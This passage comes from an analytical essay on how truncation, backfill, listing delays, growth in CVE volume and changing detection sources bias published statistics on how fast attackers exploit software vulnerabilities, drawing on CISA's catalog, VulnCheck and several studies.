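Gerlach also points out that the Clock uses a trimmed mean. He argues that, with the extremes removed, the mean can be negative only if most of the distribution has moved to before disclosure. In the example, trimming the lowest and highest 5% lowers the mean after 90 days only slightly, to about minus 36. Most of the *listed* flaws are zero-days by then, but zero-days make up only 30% of all the flaws that attackers will exploit.

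The trimmed mean can also be negative when most of the values are positive, even in complete data. For example, if attackers exploit 30% of flaws 60 days before publication and the other 70% ten days after it, the trimmed mean is about minus nine days.

None of this shows that truncation produced the figure of minus 23 hours. The Clock's mean for 2026 was 2.4 days in May, based on 44 vulnerabilities. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that it was about three hours on July 1, based on about 73. The vulnerabilities had more follow-up on average as the year went on, so truncation alone would have made the mean rise, but it fell. With so few vulnerabilities, a handful of new zero-days exploited long before disclosure could have caused the drop. Either way, the figure is too unstable to support a claim that attackers now usually strike before disclosure.

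### When the number of vulnerabilities is growing

Grouping vulnerabilities by exploitation date instead of publication date avoids truncation. A flaw exploited in 2025 has a known delay, whether it became public that year or in 2012. But this grouping introduces a different bias when the number of vulnerabilities is growing.

Suppose the number of vulnerabilities published doubles every year. Those that attackers exploit today after a one-year delay come from a cohort half the size of today's, and those they exploit after a three-year delay come from one an eighth of the size. Short delays are therefore over-represented among today's exploitations, simply because there are more recent vulnerabilities to exploit. Charniga and colleagues call this dynamical bias. They recommend grouping cases by the date of the first event, here publication, and correcting for truncation, which they consider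 generally more robust.

Park, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*, derive the size of the bias. If the number of first events grows exponentially at rate r, a delay of t days appears among today's second events with its true frequency multiplied by e^(−rt), and then rescaled so that all the frequencies add up to one. For an exponential distribution with mean m, the true frequency is proportional to e^(−t/m), so the product is proportional to e^(−t(1/m + r)). That is another exponential distribution, with mean

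1 / (1/m + r) = m / (1 + rm).

With yearly doubling, r is about 0.0019 per day, so a mean delay of 500 days shrinks to about 256.

The effect can be just as strong in epidemics. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) assumed that cases grew at a rate of 0.25 per day, doubling in under three days, and estimated that one delay averaged 5.14 days after correction. Weighting that distribution as Park and colleagues do gives a mean of only about 2.8 days when patients are grouped by the second event.

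The weighting also applies to negative delays, where it makes zero-days appear more common. A flaw exploited 60 days before publication belongs to the cohort published 60 days after the exploitation, and later cohorts are larger. The next table assumes the same unchanging attackers but groups vulnerabilities by date of exploitation.

| Growth in the number of vulnerabilities | Zero-day share | Median (days) | Mean (days) |
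|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 168 | 332 |
| 23% a year for many years | 36% | 95 | 227 |
| The same, then one year of doubling | 45% | 25 | 159 |
| Doubling every year for many years | 48% | 8 | 103 |

Steady growth makes exploitation look faster than it really was by the same amount every year, so it creates no trend. A trend appears when growth speeds up. One year of doubling after years of 23% growth lowers the median time to exploitation from 95 days to 25, even though attackers are no faster.

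The number of CVE records grew by an average of about 23% a year from 2021 to 2025, then more than doubled between the first ten months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. This growth could cause a jump in 2026 in measures grouped by year of exploitation, such as Garrity's share of vulnerabilities exploited by publication day, even if attackers' speed didn't change. The rise Garrity found from 2024 to 2025 probably has another cause, since the number of records grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024.

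The actual jump may be smaller than in the table. The bias depends on growth in the number of flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, and many of the additional records may describe flaws that nobody will exploit.

### Signs of both biases in published charts

Analysts who chart exploitation speed usually don't mention either bias, but readers can often find them by checking how the vulnerabilities are grouped and when the analyst retrieved the data. Two analyses of nearly the same catalog show how much the grouping matters. *Certifying Ghosts* used the exploited vulnerabilities in the European Union's database, 99.8% of which are also in CISA's catalog. It grouped them by publication year and found that the mean time from publication to listing fell from 3.9 years for vulnerabilities published in 2018 to five days for those published in 2026. Aviatrix, a cloud networking and security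 company, measured the same interval in CISA's catalog but grouped the vulnerabilities by the year CISA listed them.

| | Grouped by publication year (*Certifying Ghosts*) | Grouped by listing year (Aviatrix) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | July 1, 2026 | June 5, 2026 |
| Mean for 2026 | 5 days | 722 days |
| Median for 2023 | 5 days | 15 days |
| Direction since 2023 | Mean down, median in single digits | Mean and median up |

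By July 1, a vulnerability published in 2026 had been public for at most 181 days, so the mean of five days couldn't include any cases that took longer. The mean of 722 days includes old flaws that CISA listed in 2026. Neither figure is a good estimate of how fast attackers will exploit the flaws of 2026. The rise in Aviatrix's figures doesn't show that attackers are slowing down, because it depends on how many old flaws CISA adds. The 90-day limit that Lbath and colleagues set avoids both problems because it is the same for every year.

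*Certifying Ghosts* compares its European series with the Clock's and concludes that the decline is robust because it appears under two different rules for dating exploitation. But both series group vulnerabilities by publication year, so both miss recent ones that will take longer to be exploited, and their agreement can't rule out truncation. The paper discusses other problems, including imprecise dates, the late entry of old flaws and the volatility of the 2026 figure, but not truncation. The limitations on the Zero Day Clock's early "About" page don't mention it either, and Brian Martin, writing as jericho, didn't raise it.

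Survival curves, which here show the share of vulnerabilities not yet exploited after a given time, can be especially misleading. The Clock publishes one for each year, and Tom's Hardware described the 2026 curve as showing that no vulnerabilities remain unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% for the previous year. But the curve includes only flaws that attackers have already exploited. The share still unexploited after t days is therefore 1 − F(t)/F(L), which must reach zero by t = L, regardless of how attackers behave.

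In the example with unchanging attackers, 64% of the flaws that attackers will eventually exploit are still unexploited six weeks after publication. A curve of this share drawn from a catalog with 90 days of follow-up is at 14% by then, and one drawn from six weeks of follow-up is at zero. In a real cohort, which includes flaws of different ages, the curve reaches zero at the longest time to exploitation recorded so far. A curve that reaches zero for the current year is therefore a sign of truncation and gives little evidence of how long defenders have.

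The missing cases also make exploitation look rarer. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that the exploited share of all CVE records in the Clock's data has fallen from about 1.5% to under 1%. Some of that decline may be real, because the number of records has grown so much. But truncation would also make exploitation appear both faster and rarer toward the present, since the slow cases are missing from both calculations.

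Aviatrix gives the clearest warning that "only the fast exploitations have surfaced" for recent years. It asks readers to treat its 2025 and 2026 figures as provisional and expects them to rise as the catalog matures. It attributes most of the apparent fall in the exploited share to the same cause. It calls the problem right-censoring, but it describes right truncation.

Aviatrix goes too far when it attributes the absence of zero-days among the 128 vulnerabilities that CISA listed in the first five months of 2026 to evidence that arrives late. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that CISA listed before the NVD published it, and later evidence of an earlier attack would change neither date.

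Another test is to compare two readings of the same cohort. If slow cases were missing from the first reading, the later one should have more vulnerabilities and a longer average delay. This works only if new cases are still added to old cohorts, which may not happen in the Clock. Its total rose from 3,515 in May 2026 to 3,549 in July, but about 29 of the 34 additions were from 2026. The counts for 2018 and 2024 didn't change. The mean for 2025 was 21 days in May and 21.5 in August.

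Attackers almost certainly began exploiting more than a handful of older flaws in those months. The gap between Garrity's total for 2025 and the Clock's suggests that VulnCheck adds several hundred older flaws to its catalog each year. If the Clock isn't adding them to its earlier cohorts, its figures for 2024 and 2025 will stay too low no matter how much time passes.

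## Catalog launches, backfill and listing delays

Truncation makes attackers look faster than they were on recent vulnerabilities. They can also look slower than they were on older ones, because they exploited many of those before anyone kept a catalog. If a catalog dates such an attack by the day it listed the vulnerability, the measured delay runs at least until the catalog's launch.

### Attacked within a week, listed after three years

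Apache Struts is free software for building websites in Java. In April 2018, the code-analysis company Semmle reported a flaw in it that let attackers run commands on a server, and the Apache Software Foundation announced a fix on August 22. Neither gave technical details, but someone published exploit code within days, according to SecurityWeek. On August 28, Paganini (2018) reported in *Critical Apache Struts flaw CVE-2018-11776 exploited in attacks in the wild* that the security firm Volexity had already seen attacks.

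CISA's catalog didn't exist yet. It opened on November 3, 2021, and the Struts flaw was among the entries it listed that day.

| Date | Event | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2018 | Apache announces the flaw and the fix | 0 |
| August 28, 2018 | Paganini reports attacks | 6 |
| November 3, 2021 | CISA's catalog opens and lists the flaw | 1,169 |

The GCVE record labels the November 2021 date "First Seen". An analyst who treats it as the date of the first attack gets a time to exploit of 1,169 days, when the real figure was six days or less.

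Every vulnerability older than the catalog has a minimum delay of this kind. Suppose one flaw becomes public on July 1 each year and attackers always exploit it the same day. The shortest delay that CISA's listing dates could show is then:

| Publication date | Minimum delay (days) |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2018 | 1,221 |
| July 1, 2019 | 856 |
| July 1, 2020 | 490 |
| July 1, 2021 | 125 |
| July 1, 2022 | 0 |

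Because CISA's catalog launched in November 2021, a flaw published in mid-2018 has a minimum delay of 3.3 years between publication and listing. A chart that treated listing dates as exploitation dates would show attackers going from needing more than three years to exploiting flaws immediately, even if their speed never changed. The 3.3-year minimum is most of the 3.9-year mean that *Certifying Ghosts* reports for 2018 in European data. The Zero Day Clock's median of 771 days for 2018 probably owes more to its other sources, because even a flaw published on the last day of that year has a minimum delay of 1,038 days in CISA's catalog.

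Some evidence suggests that attackers were already fast in those years. In the guidance to its 2021 directive, CISA cites an unnamed study of data going back to 2019, which found that attackers had exploited just under 4% of all vulnerabilities. They used 42% of these on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. The exploited share is more than twice the Clock's, so the study may have used a looser definition of exploitation. Even so, a median of two days is hard to reconcile with catalog medians of several years for the same period.

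### Backfill after the launch

CISA kept adding old flaws after the catalog opened. This is called backfill, and it often records old exploitations under the date they were entered. Aviatrix counted 555 additions in 2022, some for flaws disclosed as early as 2010. The median time from publication to listing was 1,484 days for that year's additions and between 15 and 44 days for additions from 2023 to 2026.

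Backfill makes attackers appear to get faster whether an analyst groups vulnerabilities by publication year or by listing year. The long delays fall in the older cohorts under the first grouping and in 2021 and 2022 under the second. With listing years, attackers therefore seem to become much faster in 2023, when CISA had worked through most of its backlog.

Researchers can't always replace the listing date with the date of the original attack. SecurityWeek noted that some of the old flaws seemed to have no public reports of exploitation, although CISA confirmed that attackers had used every vulnerability in the catalog.

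Old flaws still make up a sizable share of the additions. *The KEV gap*, Kjoelen's analysis for the security company Barracuda, counts 740 additions between the start of 2023 and July 2026. Of these, 132 were for flaws published before 2022, typically about five and a half years old when CISA listed them. Kjoelen interprets them as flaws that attackers had returned to. That may be true of some, but CISA warns in its guidance that adding an old flaw doesn't mean the agency is seeing current attacks. His examples include the 2008 Windows flaw that CISA listed in May 2026, which the Conficker worm was already exploiting in late 2008.

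### The sources of 3,756 exploitation dates

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of the Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg, examined how many exploitation dates have this problem. They used a copy of Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source system that combines CVE records, vendors' advisories, several KEV catalogs and reported sightings of attacks. On November 3, 2026, the copy held exploitation evidence for 3,758 identifiers. Two of them had only evidence dated after the cutoff, which left 3,756 exploitation dates.

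When several sources date the same exploitation, the system uses the earliest date. This makes sense if the dates are accurate. Nobody can record an attack before it happens, so each date is an upper bound on when exploitation began, and the earliest is the tightest bound. But one false early date overrides any number of correct later ones.

| Kind of date | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
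| Day a catalog listed the vulnerability | 2,401 | 64% |
| First detection, nearly always by a honeypot | 875 | 23% |
| Post on the messaging service Telegram, classified by a language model | 343 | 9% |
| Sighting that repeats a catalog listing | 87 | 2% |
| Other sightings | 50 | 1% |

Many of the listing dates come from catalog launches and imports. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy flagged all days when a single catalog listed at least 25 vulnerabilities, or when their own system in Luxembourg imported at least 25 entries from one catalog. CISA's catalog listed 287 vulnerabilities on its first day. Shadowserver's honeypot feed listed 324 on October 14, 2023, when it imported its history. On June 19, 2026, their system imported 2,523 entries from a catalog called Previdian.

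In total, 1,041 of the exploitation dates, or 28%, fall on such batch days. The attacks began earlier, often by years. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy can't correct these dates, so they leave them out when they calculate intervals. The filter would miss a backlog that a catalog enters in groups of fewer than 25.

Even with the batches removed, most zero-days can't be identified from the remaining dates. Evidence of exploitation comes before disclosure for only about 3% of the vulnerabilities whose dates could be put in order (69 of roughly 2,460). Mandiant classified 70% of the vulnerabilities in its 2023 edition as zero-days. Mandiant tracks a different set and measures from the patch rather than from disclosure, but much of the gap probably comes from using listing dates, which are rarely earlier than publication even when the attack was.

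### Four corrections

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected their data four times. The largest error involved Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. The program that collected its entries recorded each one as an attack observed on the day the code was published. In a first measurement on October 28, these entries supplied 2,225 of 5,620 exploitation dates, or 40%. Reclassifying them cut the number of vulnerabilities with exploitation evidence to 3,574, and the number apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Among vulnerabilities patched after exploitation, the median time from exploitation to patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6.

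Another correction changed the label on 949 Shadowserver dates from listings to observations. The first detections by Shadowserver's honeypots had the same dates as its catalog listings, and the system had treated them as listings. In the same step, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy began to flag the batch days.

They also found that 375 of Previdian's 3,302 entries gave the publication time of the CVE record, to the second, as the listing date. The catalog had apparently filled an empty field with the nearest available date. Read literally, these dates mean that attackers exploited all 375 flaws at the moment of publication. Including them raised the number of vulnerabilities that seemed to have been exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157, most of them by a fraction of a second. Counting every flaw exploited on publication day as a zero-day would have produced a larger error, because all 375 would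 qualify.

The last correction restored about 3,600 of Red Hat's advisories, which the system had replaced with copies from SUSE, another Linux distributor. This made 49 patch dates earlier and added 12 new ones.

Using exploit code or copied publication dates to date attacks makes attackers look too fast, while using listing dates makes them look too slow. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out or to affect every year equally. For example, a catalog's launch batch can only contain flaws that were public before the launch, so it adds long delays for those older flaws and none for flaws published later.

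Bonhomme and Dulaunoy wanted to know how long attackers exploit a flaw before a fix is available. Only 590 vulnerabilities had both an exploitation date and a patch date. They removed the batch days and the cases in which both events fell on the same day, which left 366. The patch came first in 307 of these. In the other 59, exploitation came first by a median of 7.6 days.

The interval of about a week may understate or overstate how long vendors take to fix a flaw under attack, because both dates can be late. For 50 of the 59, the exploitation date is the date of a catalog listing, which makes the interval too short if exploitation began earlier. For 42, the patch date comes from Red Hat, which often packages a fix after the original developers have released it, and that delay makes the interval too long.

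Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that open records are good enough to calculate such intervals for individual vulnerabilities and to trace every date to its source, which is how they caught the errors. They don't think the records can yet support claims about how long attacks go on before a fix. They also caution that their figures describe the evidence that organizations publish in machine-readable form, which may differ from what attackers exploit. Among other remedies, they propose that catalogs publish the date of the first observed attack separately from the listing date.

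### How faster listing can look like faster attacks

The listing delay is the time from first exploitation to the catalog entry that records it. If an analyst uses listing dates, the recorded time to exploit is the real time to exploit plus the listing delay. When the listing delay shrinks, the recorded time to exploit also shrinks, even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

Suppose attackers exploit three flaws every year: one ten days before its publication, one five days after and one 40 days after. At first, the catalog takes 30 days to list an exploited flaw. Later, its operators hire more analysts and the delay falls to 12 days.

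| Flaw | Real time to exploit (days) | Recorded with a 30-day delay | Recorded with a 12-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 35 | 17 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 52 |
| Median | 5 | 35 | 17 |

The recorded median falls by half, and the catalog now has a flaw that attackers seem to have exploited within two days of publication, although it was actually a zero-day. Slower listing can also hide a real change. If attackers exploited flaws 18 days sooner but the catalog took 18 days longer to list them after exploitation, the recorded median wouldn't change.

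Catalogs differ in how quickly they record exploitation. In October 2025, the security company Tenable compared CISA's catalog with its own database. The median time from disclosure to known exploitation was ten days in CISA's catalog and five in Tenable's. The averages were proportionally closer, at 50 and 42 days. An analyst who switched from CISA's dates to Tenable's partway through a series could wrongly conclude that attackers had become twice as fast.

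Few analysts have measured the listing delay directly, since that requires a reliable date for the attack. Nucleus' *Exploited Before CISA KEV* reviewed all 122 vulnerabilities that CISA added between October 2025 and March 2026 and found earlier confirmation of attacks for only eight, with a median lead of 5.5 days. Attackers must have exploited the other 114 before CISA listed them too, because CISA requires evidence of exploitation. *TIBlender* (2026), which describes a system that searches social media for signs of attacks, gives eight flaws from 2026 that the system detected between 0.4 and 13.4 days before CISA listed them. Half of these leads were shorter than a day and a half. Both sets of eight include only cases where somebody was ahead of CISA, so they can't establish the typical delay.

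### How CISA decides when to list a flaw

CISA promises in its guidance to update the catalog within 24 hours of known evidence of exploitation, but most of the listing delay can come before those 24 hours begin. Someone has to notice the attack and tell CISA, or publish a report that its analysts find in their daily searches. CISA then discusses the evidence with whoever reported it, or traces a news story to its original source. If the analysts aren't fully convinced, they make an internal note and wait for better evidence. A flaw with solid evidence may still have to wait for a CVE identifier or a remedy.

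Beardsley, the former head of the catalog, says one reason for this caution is that each listing forces more than 100 federal agencies to act, which is why he calls every entry a "million-dollar bug". A mistaken listing would also damage CISA's reputation. VulnCheck's customers can ignore an entry, so an error in its catalog does less harm.

Beardsley compared CISA's listing dates with the dates exploits appeared in Metasploit and Nuclei, two widely used collections of attack and testing tools. The public exploit usually came first, sometimes by years. More recently, the two dates have moved closer together. He suspects that reports of attacks prompt both the listing and the work on public exploits.

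He also found that CISA almost always lists a flaw after its CVE record is published, with some exceptions. CISA requires a CVE identifier, which can exist before the record is public, and it routinely lists Apple flaws a few days before their records appear. For two other flaws, one from Red Hat and one from Mozilla, the record appeared more than nine months after the listing. These dates would give times to exploit of −287 and −290 days, purely because the records were published late.

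Office routines add to the delay. Only 11% of additions up to January 2026 fell on a Friday, about half the 20% expected if additions were spread evenly over the working week. Beardsley reports that Friday additions became more common in mid-2025. If CISA used to hold some flaws until Monday and now lists them on Friday, the recorded time to exploit for such flaws has fallen by three days. With medians of a week or two, that change could show up in the data.

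### Whether CISA has become faster or slower

Kjoelen's count for Barracuda seems to show that CISA has become slower to list flaws. Among the 608 additions he counted for flaws published in 2022 or later, the median time from publication to listing was nine days. CISA listed 48% of them within a week and 90% within about ten months. By year of listing, the median rose from six days in 2023 to nine in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 14 in the first part of 2026.

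The rise may come from how he defined the group. A flaw from January 2022 still counts as new if CISA lists it in 2026, four years later. Flaws in this group that were added in 2023 had gaps of at most two years. Each listing year can therefore include longer gaps than the one before, so the median can rise even if CISA works at a constant speed.

Kjoelen also argues that a flaw listed within a week of publication was almost certainly under attack before it became public. He therefore treats the 48% as a minimum for the share of new flaws exploited before publication. React2Shell is a counterexample, because CISA listed it two days after publication but the first recorded attempts came in the hours after the announcement. A week is long enough for attackers to start exploiting a flaw after publication and for CISA to confirm the attacks.

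A fairer test gives each group of flaws the same amount of time to be listed. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compares two systems for ranking vulnerabilities, but its counts also show how soon CISA listed flaws from two periods. Both groups had 210 days of follow-up.

| Publication period | Listed within 210 days | Of these, within 7 days | Of these, within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
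| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 132 | 70 (53%) | 92 (70%) |
| January 1 to March 31, 2026 | 44 | 27 (61%) | 33 (75%) |

CISA seems to have been slightly faster in 2026, but with only 44 listings the difference could easily be chance. The 90-day comparison by Lbath and colleagues also showed no noticeable change, although Rapid7's median for new, high-severity flaws fell in 2025. There is little evidence that CISA's speed has changed much since it finished most of its backfill.

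All these figures combine how quickly attackers exploit a flaw with how quickly CISA lists it. The stable results could mean that neither has changed, or that changes in one have offset changes in the other. The figures are also poor at detecting a shift toward zero-days. If attackers began exploiting a flaw two weeks before publication instead of two days after it, CISA would usually still list it after publication, and the recorded interval might shrink by only a few days.

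The June 2026 directive could change how quickly CISA lists flaws. CISA has kept much the same formal criteria for listing, but runZero expects the usual deadline for fixing a listed flaw to fall from two or three weeks to three days. Shorter deadlines make a mistaken listing more disruptive, which could lead CISA to spend longer checking evidence. They also make a late listing more dangerous, which could lead it to list flaws sooner. Either response would change the recorded time to exploit for flaws published from mid-2026 onward, even if attackers were no faster or slower.

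## Changes in who is looking and what gets counted

A catalog can list an attack only if somebody notices it. Ascertainment, the share of real events that observers detect and record, changes whenever people look harder, look in new places or change what counts as an event. Suppose, for example, that a virus infects 1,000 people every week. If doctors test only hospital patients, they might find 50 cases a week, on average ten days after infection. If the city then offers free tests to everyone, doctors might find 400 cases a week, on average four days after infection. Recorded cases rise eightfold and the average delay falls by more than half, although the virus spreads as before.

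More testing can also lengthen the average delay between infection and detection. An antibody test finds people who had the infection months ago and never knew it. If the city adds them to its case count, the average jumps.

Better detection of exploitation can shorten or lengthen the measured time to exploit, so an analyst who knows only that detection improved can't tell which way it moved the trend. Suppose a catalog holds three flaws whose first recorded attacks came 20, 30 and 40 days after publication. With better sensors, observers might have detected the same attackers after 2, 5 and 10 days, and the median would fall from 30 days to 5. But the new sensors might instead imitate old routers that nobody was watching, and reveal attacks on two more flaws 900 and 1,500 days after publication. Then the median would rise from 30 days to 40, and the mean from 30 to 498.

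### New observers in VulnCheck's catalog

Most of the Zero Day Clock's dates come from VulnCheck's catalog, whose sources have changed a lot since 2024. For each vulnerability, VulnCheck records who first published evidence of exploitation.

| Period | Vulnerabilities first reported as exploited | First reporters | Change in sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 768 | 112 | VulnCheck adds Shadowserver in January |
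| 2025 | 884 | 118 | VulnCheck adds CrowdSec and starts its own decoy hosts |
| First half of 2026 | 495 | 79 | Patchstack becomes the leading first reporter |

According to SecurityWeek, the number of newly reported vulnerabilities spiked in January 2024, when VulnCheck began using Shadowserver's data. VulnCheck's researchers said such spikes "underscore how industry events and new resources impact reporting volumes", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *768 CVEs Exploited in the Wild in 2024*. In 2025, Shadowserver was still the most frequent first reporter, but Garrity found the largest increases at CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users' servers, and at VulnCheck itself.

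According to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), Patchstack, a company that protects WordPress websites, was first to report 70 of the 495 vulnerabilities for early 2026. CrowdSec was first for 64, Shadowserver for 57, VulnCheck for 37, the WordPress security firm Wordfence for 20 and CISA for only 19. Shadowserver, CrowdSec and VulnCheck's own team account for 158 first reports, or 32%, and all three either joined the catalog or greatly expanded their part in it after the start of 2024. Other observers would have reported some of these attacks eventually, so the new sources may have added fewer than 158 vulnerabilities. They would also have given earlier dates to some that the catalog would have listed anyway.

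### WordPress plugins

WordPress is free software for building websites, and its users extend it with tens of thousands of plugins, many by small developers. An attacker can exploit a plugin flaw that has no CVE identifier, but most catalogs can't count the attack until the flaw has one. After Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan all began issuing many more identifiers for plugin flaws, the number of WordPress entries grew. Garrity found that the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose significantly from 2024, and that the rise closely matched this growth.

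Content management systems, the category that includes WordPress, made up 163 of the 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. In the first half of 2026 they made up a third of 495, or about 165, roughly as many as in all of 2025. All other categories together fell from an average of about 360 per half-year to about 330. If VulnCheck defined its categories the same way in both reports, content management systems account for all of the growth in its catalog.

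Some of that growth is probably real. Australia's signals intelligence agency warned in 2026 of a large campaign against content management systems. But when the firms that watch for attacks on plugins also issue the identifiers needed to count those attacks, we can't tell from the catalog how much of the growth comes from more attacks and how much from more recording.

### How a change of mix moves the median

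Suppose attackers exploit flaws in content management systems at an even rate over the first 20 days after publication, and all other flaws at an even rate over the first 300 days. If these content management flaws make up 18% of the catalog, as they did in 2025, the median time to exploit is 117 days. If their share rises to a third, the median falls to 75 days, even though attackers exploit each kind of flaw as fast as before.

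The median moves the other way if attackers are slower to exploit website software. In the second row of the table, they spread those attacks over 600 days and other attacks over 200.

| Attacks on website software spread over | Other attacks spread over | Median at 18% website software | Median at one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 300 days | 117 days | 75 days |
| 600 days | 200 days | 114 days | 129 days |

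These delays are invented, but the first row is close to VulnCheck's real figures, whose median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. That similarity doesn't make the change of mix the likely cause, because the explanation requires very fast attacks on website software. Garrity doesn't include website software among the fastest categories, which he lists as security tools, developer tools, device management platforms and desktop applications. If attacks on website software are slower than average, the change of mix has hidden part of a real acceleration.

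An analyst can check for this by calculating the median separately for each category, or by weighting the categories to keep their shares constant from year to year. Lbath and colleagues used the second method on a different measure, the share of CVE records rated critical or high. That share rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. It still rose when they held the mix of issuers at its 2025 level, so a change in the mix wasn't the cause.

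### Twice as many CVE records

Issuers published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. According to Lbath and colleagues, the monthly count nearly quadrupled in 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Two thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft.

Much of this is better detection of flaws that already existed. Where the age of the code is known, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe bugs at least ten years old per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. The number of people credited with finding a flaw rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to people who had never been credited before. Lbath and colleagues counted 268 records from 2025 that credit an AI system with the discovery, and 2,290 from January to October 2026. The later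 figure is less than 3% of all records, but most records don't mention any tool.

The rapid growth in published records makes exploitation look rarer. Garrity found that the ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to newly published records fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have no use for many of the additional flaws. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software in 2026 as a year earlier, compared with 1.6 times for third parties such as researchers. A vendor that finds a flaw in its own code can often fix it before anyone outside knows.

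AI systems don't seem to be finding especially attractive targets either. Garrity identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, of which 14, or 1.3%, were confirmed to have been exploited. That is close to the share for all vulnerabilities, although many were so new that attackers had had little time to use them.

New CVE records can also directly change the measured time to exploit, because they set the date it is counted from. VulnCheck published the records for 34 of the 495 vulnerabilities, as part of an effort to get exploited flaws identified and documented sooner. When an issuer creates a record because it has seen an attack, the flaw looks like a zero-day. More records created this way would raise the share of flaws counted as zero-days even if attackers did nothing differently.

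### How many exploited vulnerabilities are there?

Catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities differ greatly in size. The March 2026 figures come from Brian Martin of VulnDB, writing as jericho, and the November figures come from Bonhomme and Dulaunoy.

| Catalog | Entries | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU network of national incident response teams | 82 | November 2026 |
| Shadowserver's honeypot feed | 1,283 | November 2026 |
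| CISA | 1,536 | March 2026 |
| EU vulnerability database | 1,547 | March 2026 |
| Previdian | 3,302 | November 2026 |
| VulnCheck | 4,621 | March 2026 |
| VulnDB | 6,810 | March 2026 |

A larger catalog can lack entries that a smaller one has. VulnDB had almost 50% more entries than VulnCheck's catalog, but far fewer zero-days for 2024 than the Zero Day Clock (89 against 320). Martin was puzzled that VulnDB also had fewer exploited vulnerabilities than the Clock for 2025 and 2026, despite its larger total. One reason may be that he has spent years searching old material for attacks, so more of his entries are historical. He also audited VulnCheck's catalog and found dozens of entries that he thought didn't belong. More than 800 of VulnDB's entries have no CVE identifier, so studies based on CVE records can't include them.

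Martin gives one reason why most catalogs have so few entries from early years. The first intrusion detection systems, which search network traffic for signs of attack, had signatures for particular CVE identifiers. Their makers soon switched to general signatures that could catch many variants of an attack. This improved protection but left more than 15 years of attack data with no direct link to individual vulnerabilities. Attackers may have exploited many flaws quickly in those years without the flaws appearing in a KEV catalog.

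Sensors detect far more exploitation than any of these lists record. Empirical Security has recorded exploitation activity for nearly 17,000 CVE identifiers over several years, according to its *Known (Re-)Exploited Vulnerabilities*. Only about 6% of them showed up at more than 1% of the company's collection points. Activity also came in bursts. On an average day after the first known exploitation of a flaw, the chance of seeing more was 32% for the next day and 65% within 30 days.

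When attacks are this sparse, the number of sensors strongly affects what gets recorded. If attackers target 1% of possible locations, an observer with 50 randomly placed sensors has about a 40% chance of seeing the attack. With 200 sensors, the chance is 87%. A company that expanded from 50 sensors to 200 would more than double its count of such flaws, and would catch many of those it would have found anyway sooner, even if attackers' behavior did not change.

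### Searching old data for attacks

One way to keep ascertainment steady is to store raw data continuously and search it later, once people know what to look for. The researchers who found 18 zero-days in data from 11 million computers did this. Bilge and Dumitraş (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, describe how they worked backward from known vulnerabilities in Windows and Windows programs:

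1. Find the names of the viruses and worms that exploit each vulnerability.
2. Look up the digital fingerprints of those malicious files in reports from the antivirus company Symantec's products.
3. Search a separate record of every program that participating customers had downloaded since February 2008, harmless or not, for the first appearance of each file.
4. Count the vulnerability as a zero-day if a file that exploited it appeared before the vulnerability became public.

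The download record didn't depend on whether anyone suspected a file, so later interest in a vulnerability couldn't change the date of its first appearance. Eleven of the 18 vulnerabilities had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure. Bilge and Dumitraş treat these durations, and therefore the 312-day average, as minimums because some attacks may have begun before the record did. Attacks on 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, so a few hundred honeypots would probably have missed nearly all of them.

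Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, applied the same idea to network traffic. They rented about 300 cloud servers at a time and replaced each after about ten minutes with one at a new address. The servers accepted every connection, sent nothing back and stored whatever arrived. Between March 2021 and March 2023, this network telescope collected traffic at 5 million addresses. The researchers then ran current attack signatures over the entire archive, including traffic from before the signatures existed, and removed false matches by hand.

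Pauley and colleagues found attacks on 63 vulnerabilities published during those two years. CISA had listed 44 of these, and the telescope recorded attacks on 26 of the 44 before they were listed. About half of the attacks came more than 30 days before the listing. The telescope recorded attacks before publication for 10% of its vulnerabilities, compared with 18% of CISA's when the listing date was used as the date of the first attack. More careful observation therefore didn't yield a higher share of zero-days, perhaps because attackers save unpublished flaws for chosen targets instead of trying them on random cloud addresses.

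Searching old data introduces its own errors. Pauley and colleagues suspect that some of the very early attacks were aimed at other software and matched the flaw by chance. Each method also detects only some kinds of attack. The telescope records attacks over the network on cloud addresses, and the Symantec study covered malicious programs on Windows. If attackers moved from Windows programs to firewalls, even a consistently collected record of Windows downloads would show a decline. Each study covers only a few years, so neither can show whether attackers have become faster, but a telescope that ran unchanged for a decade could.

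### Estimating what every list missed

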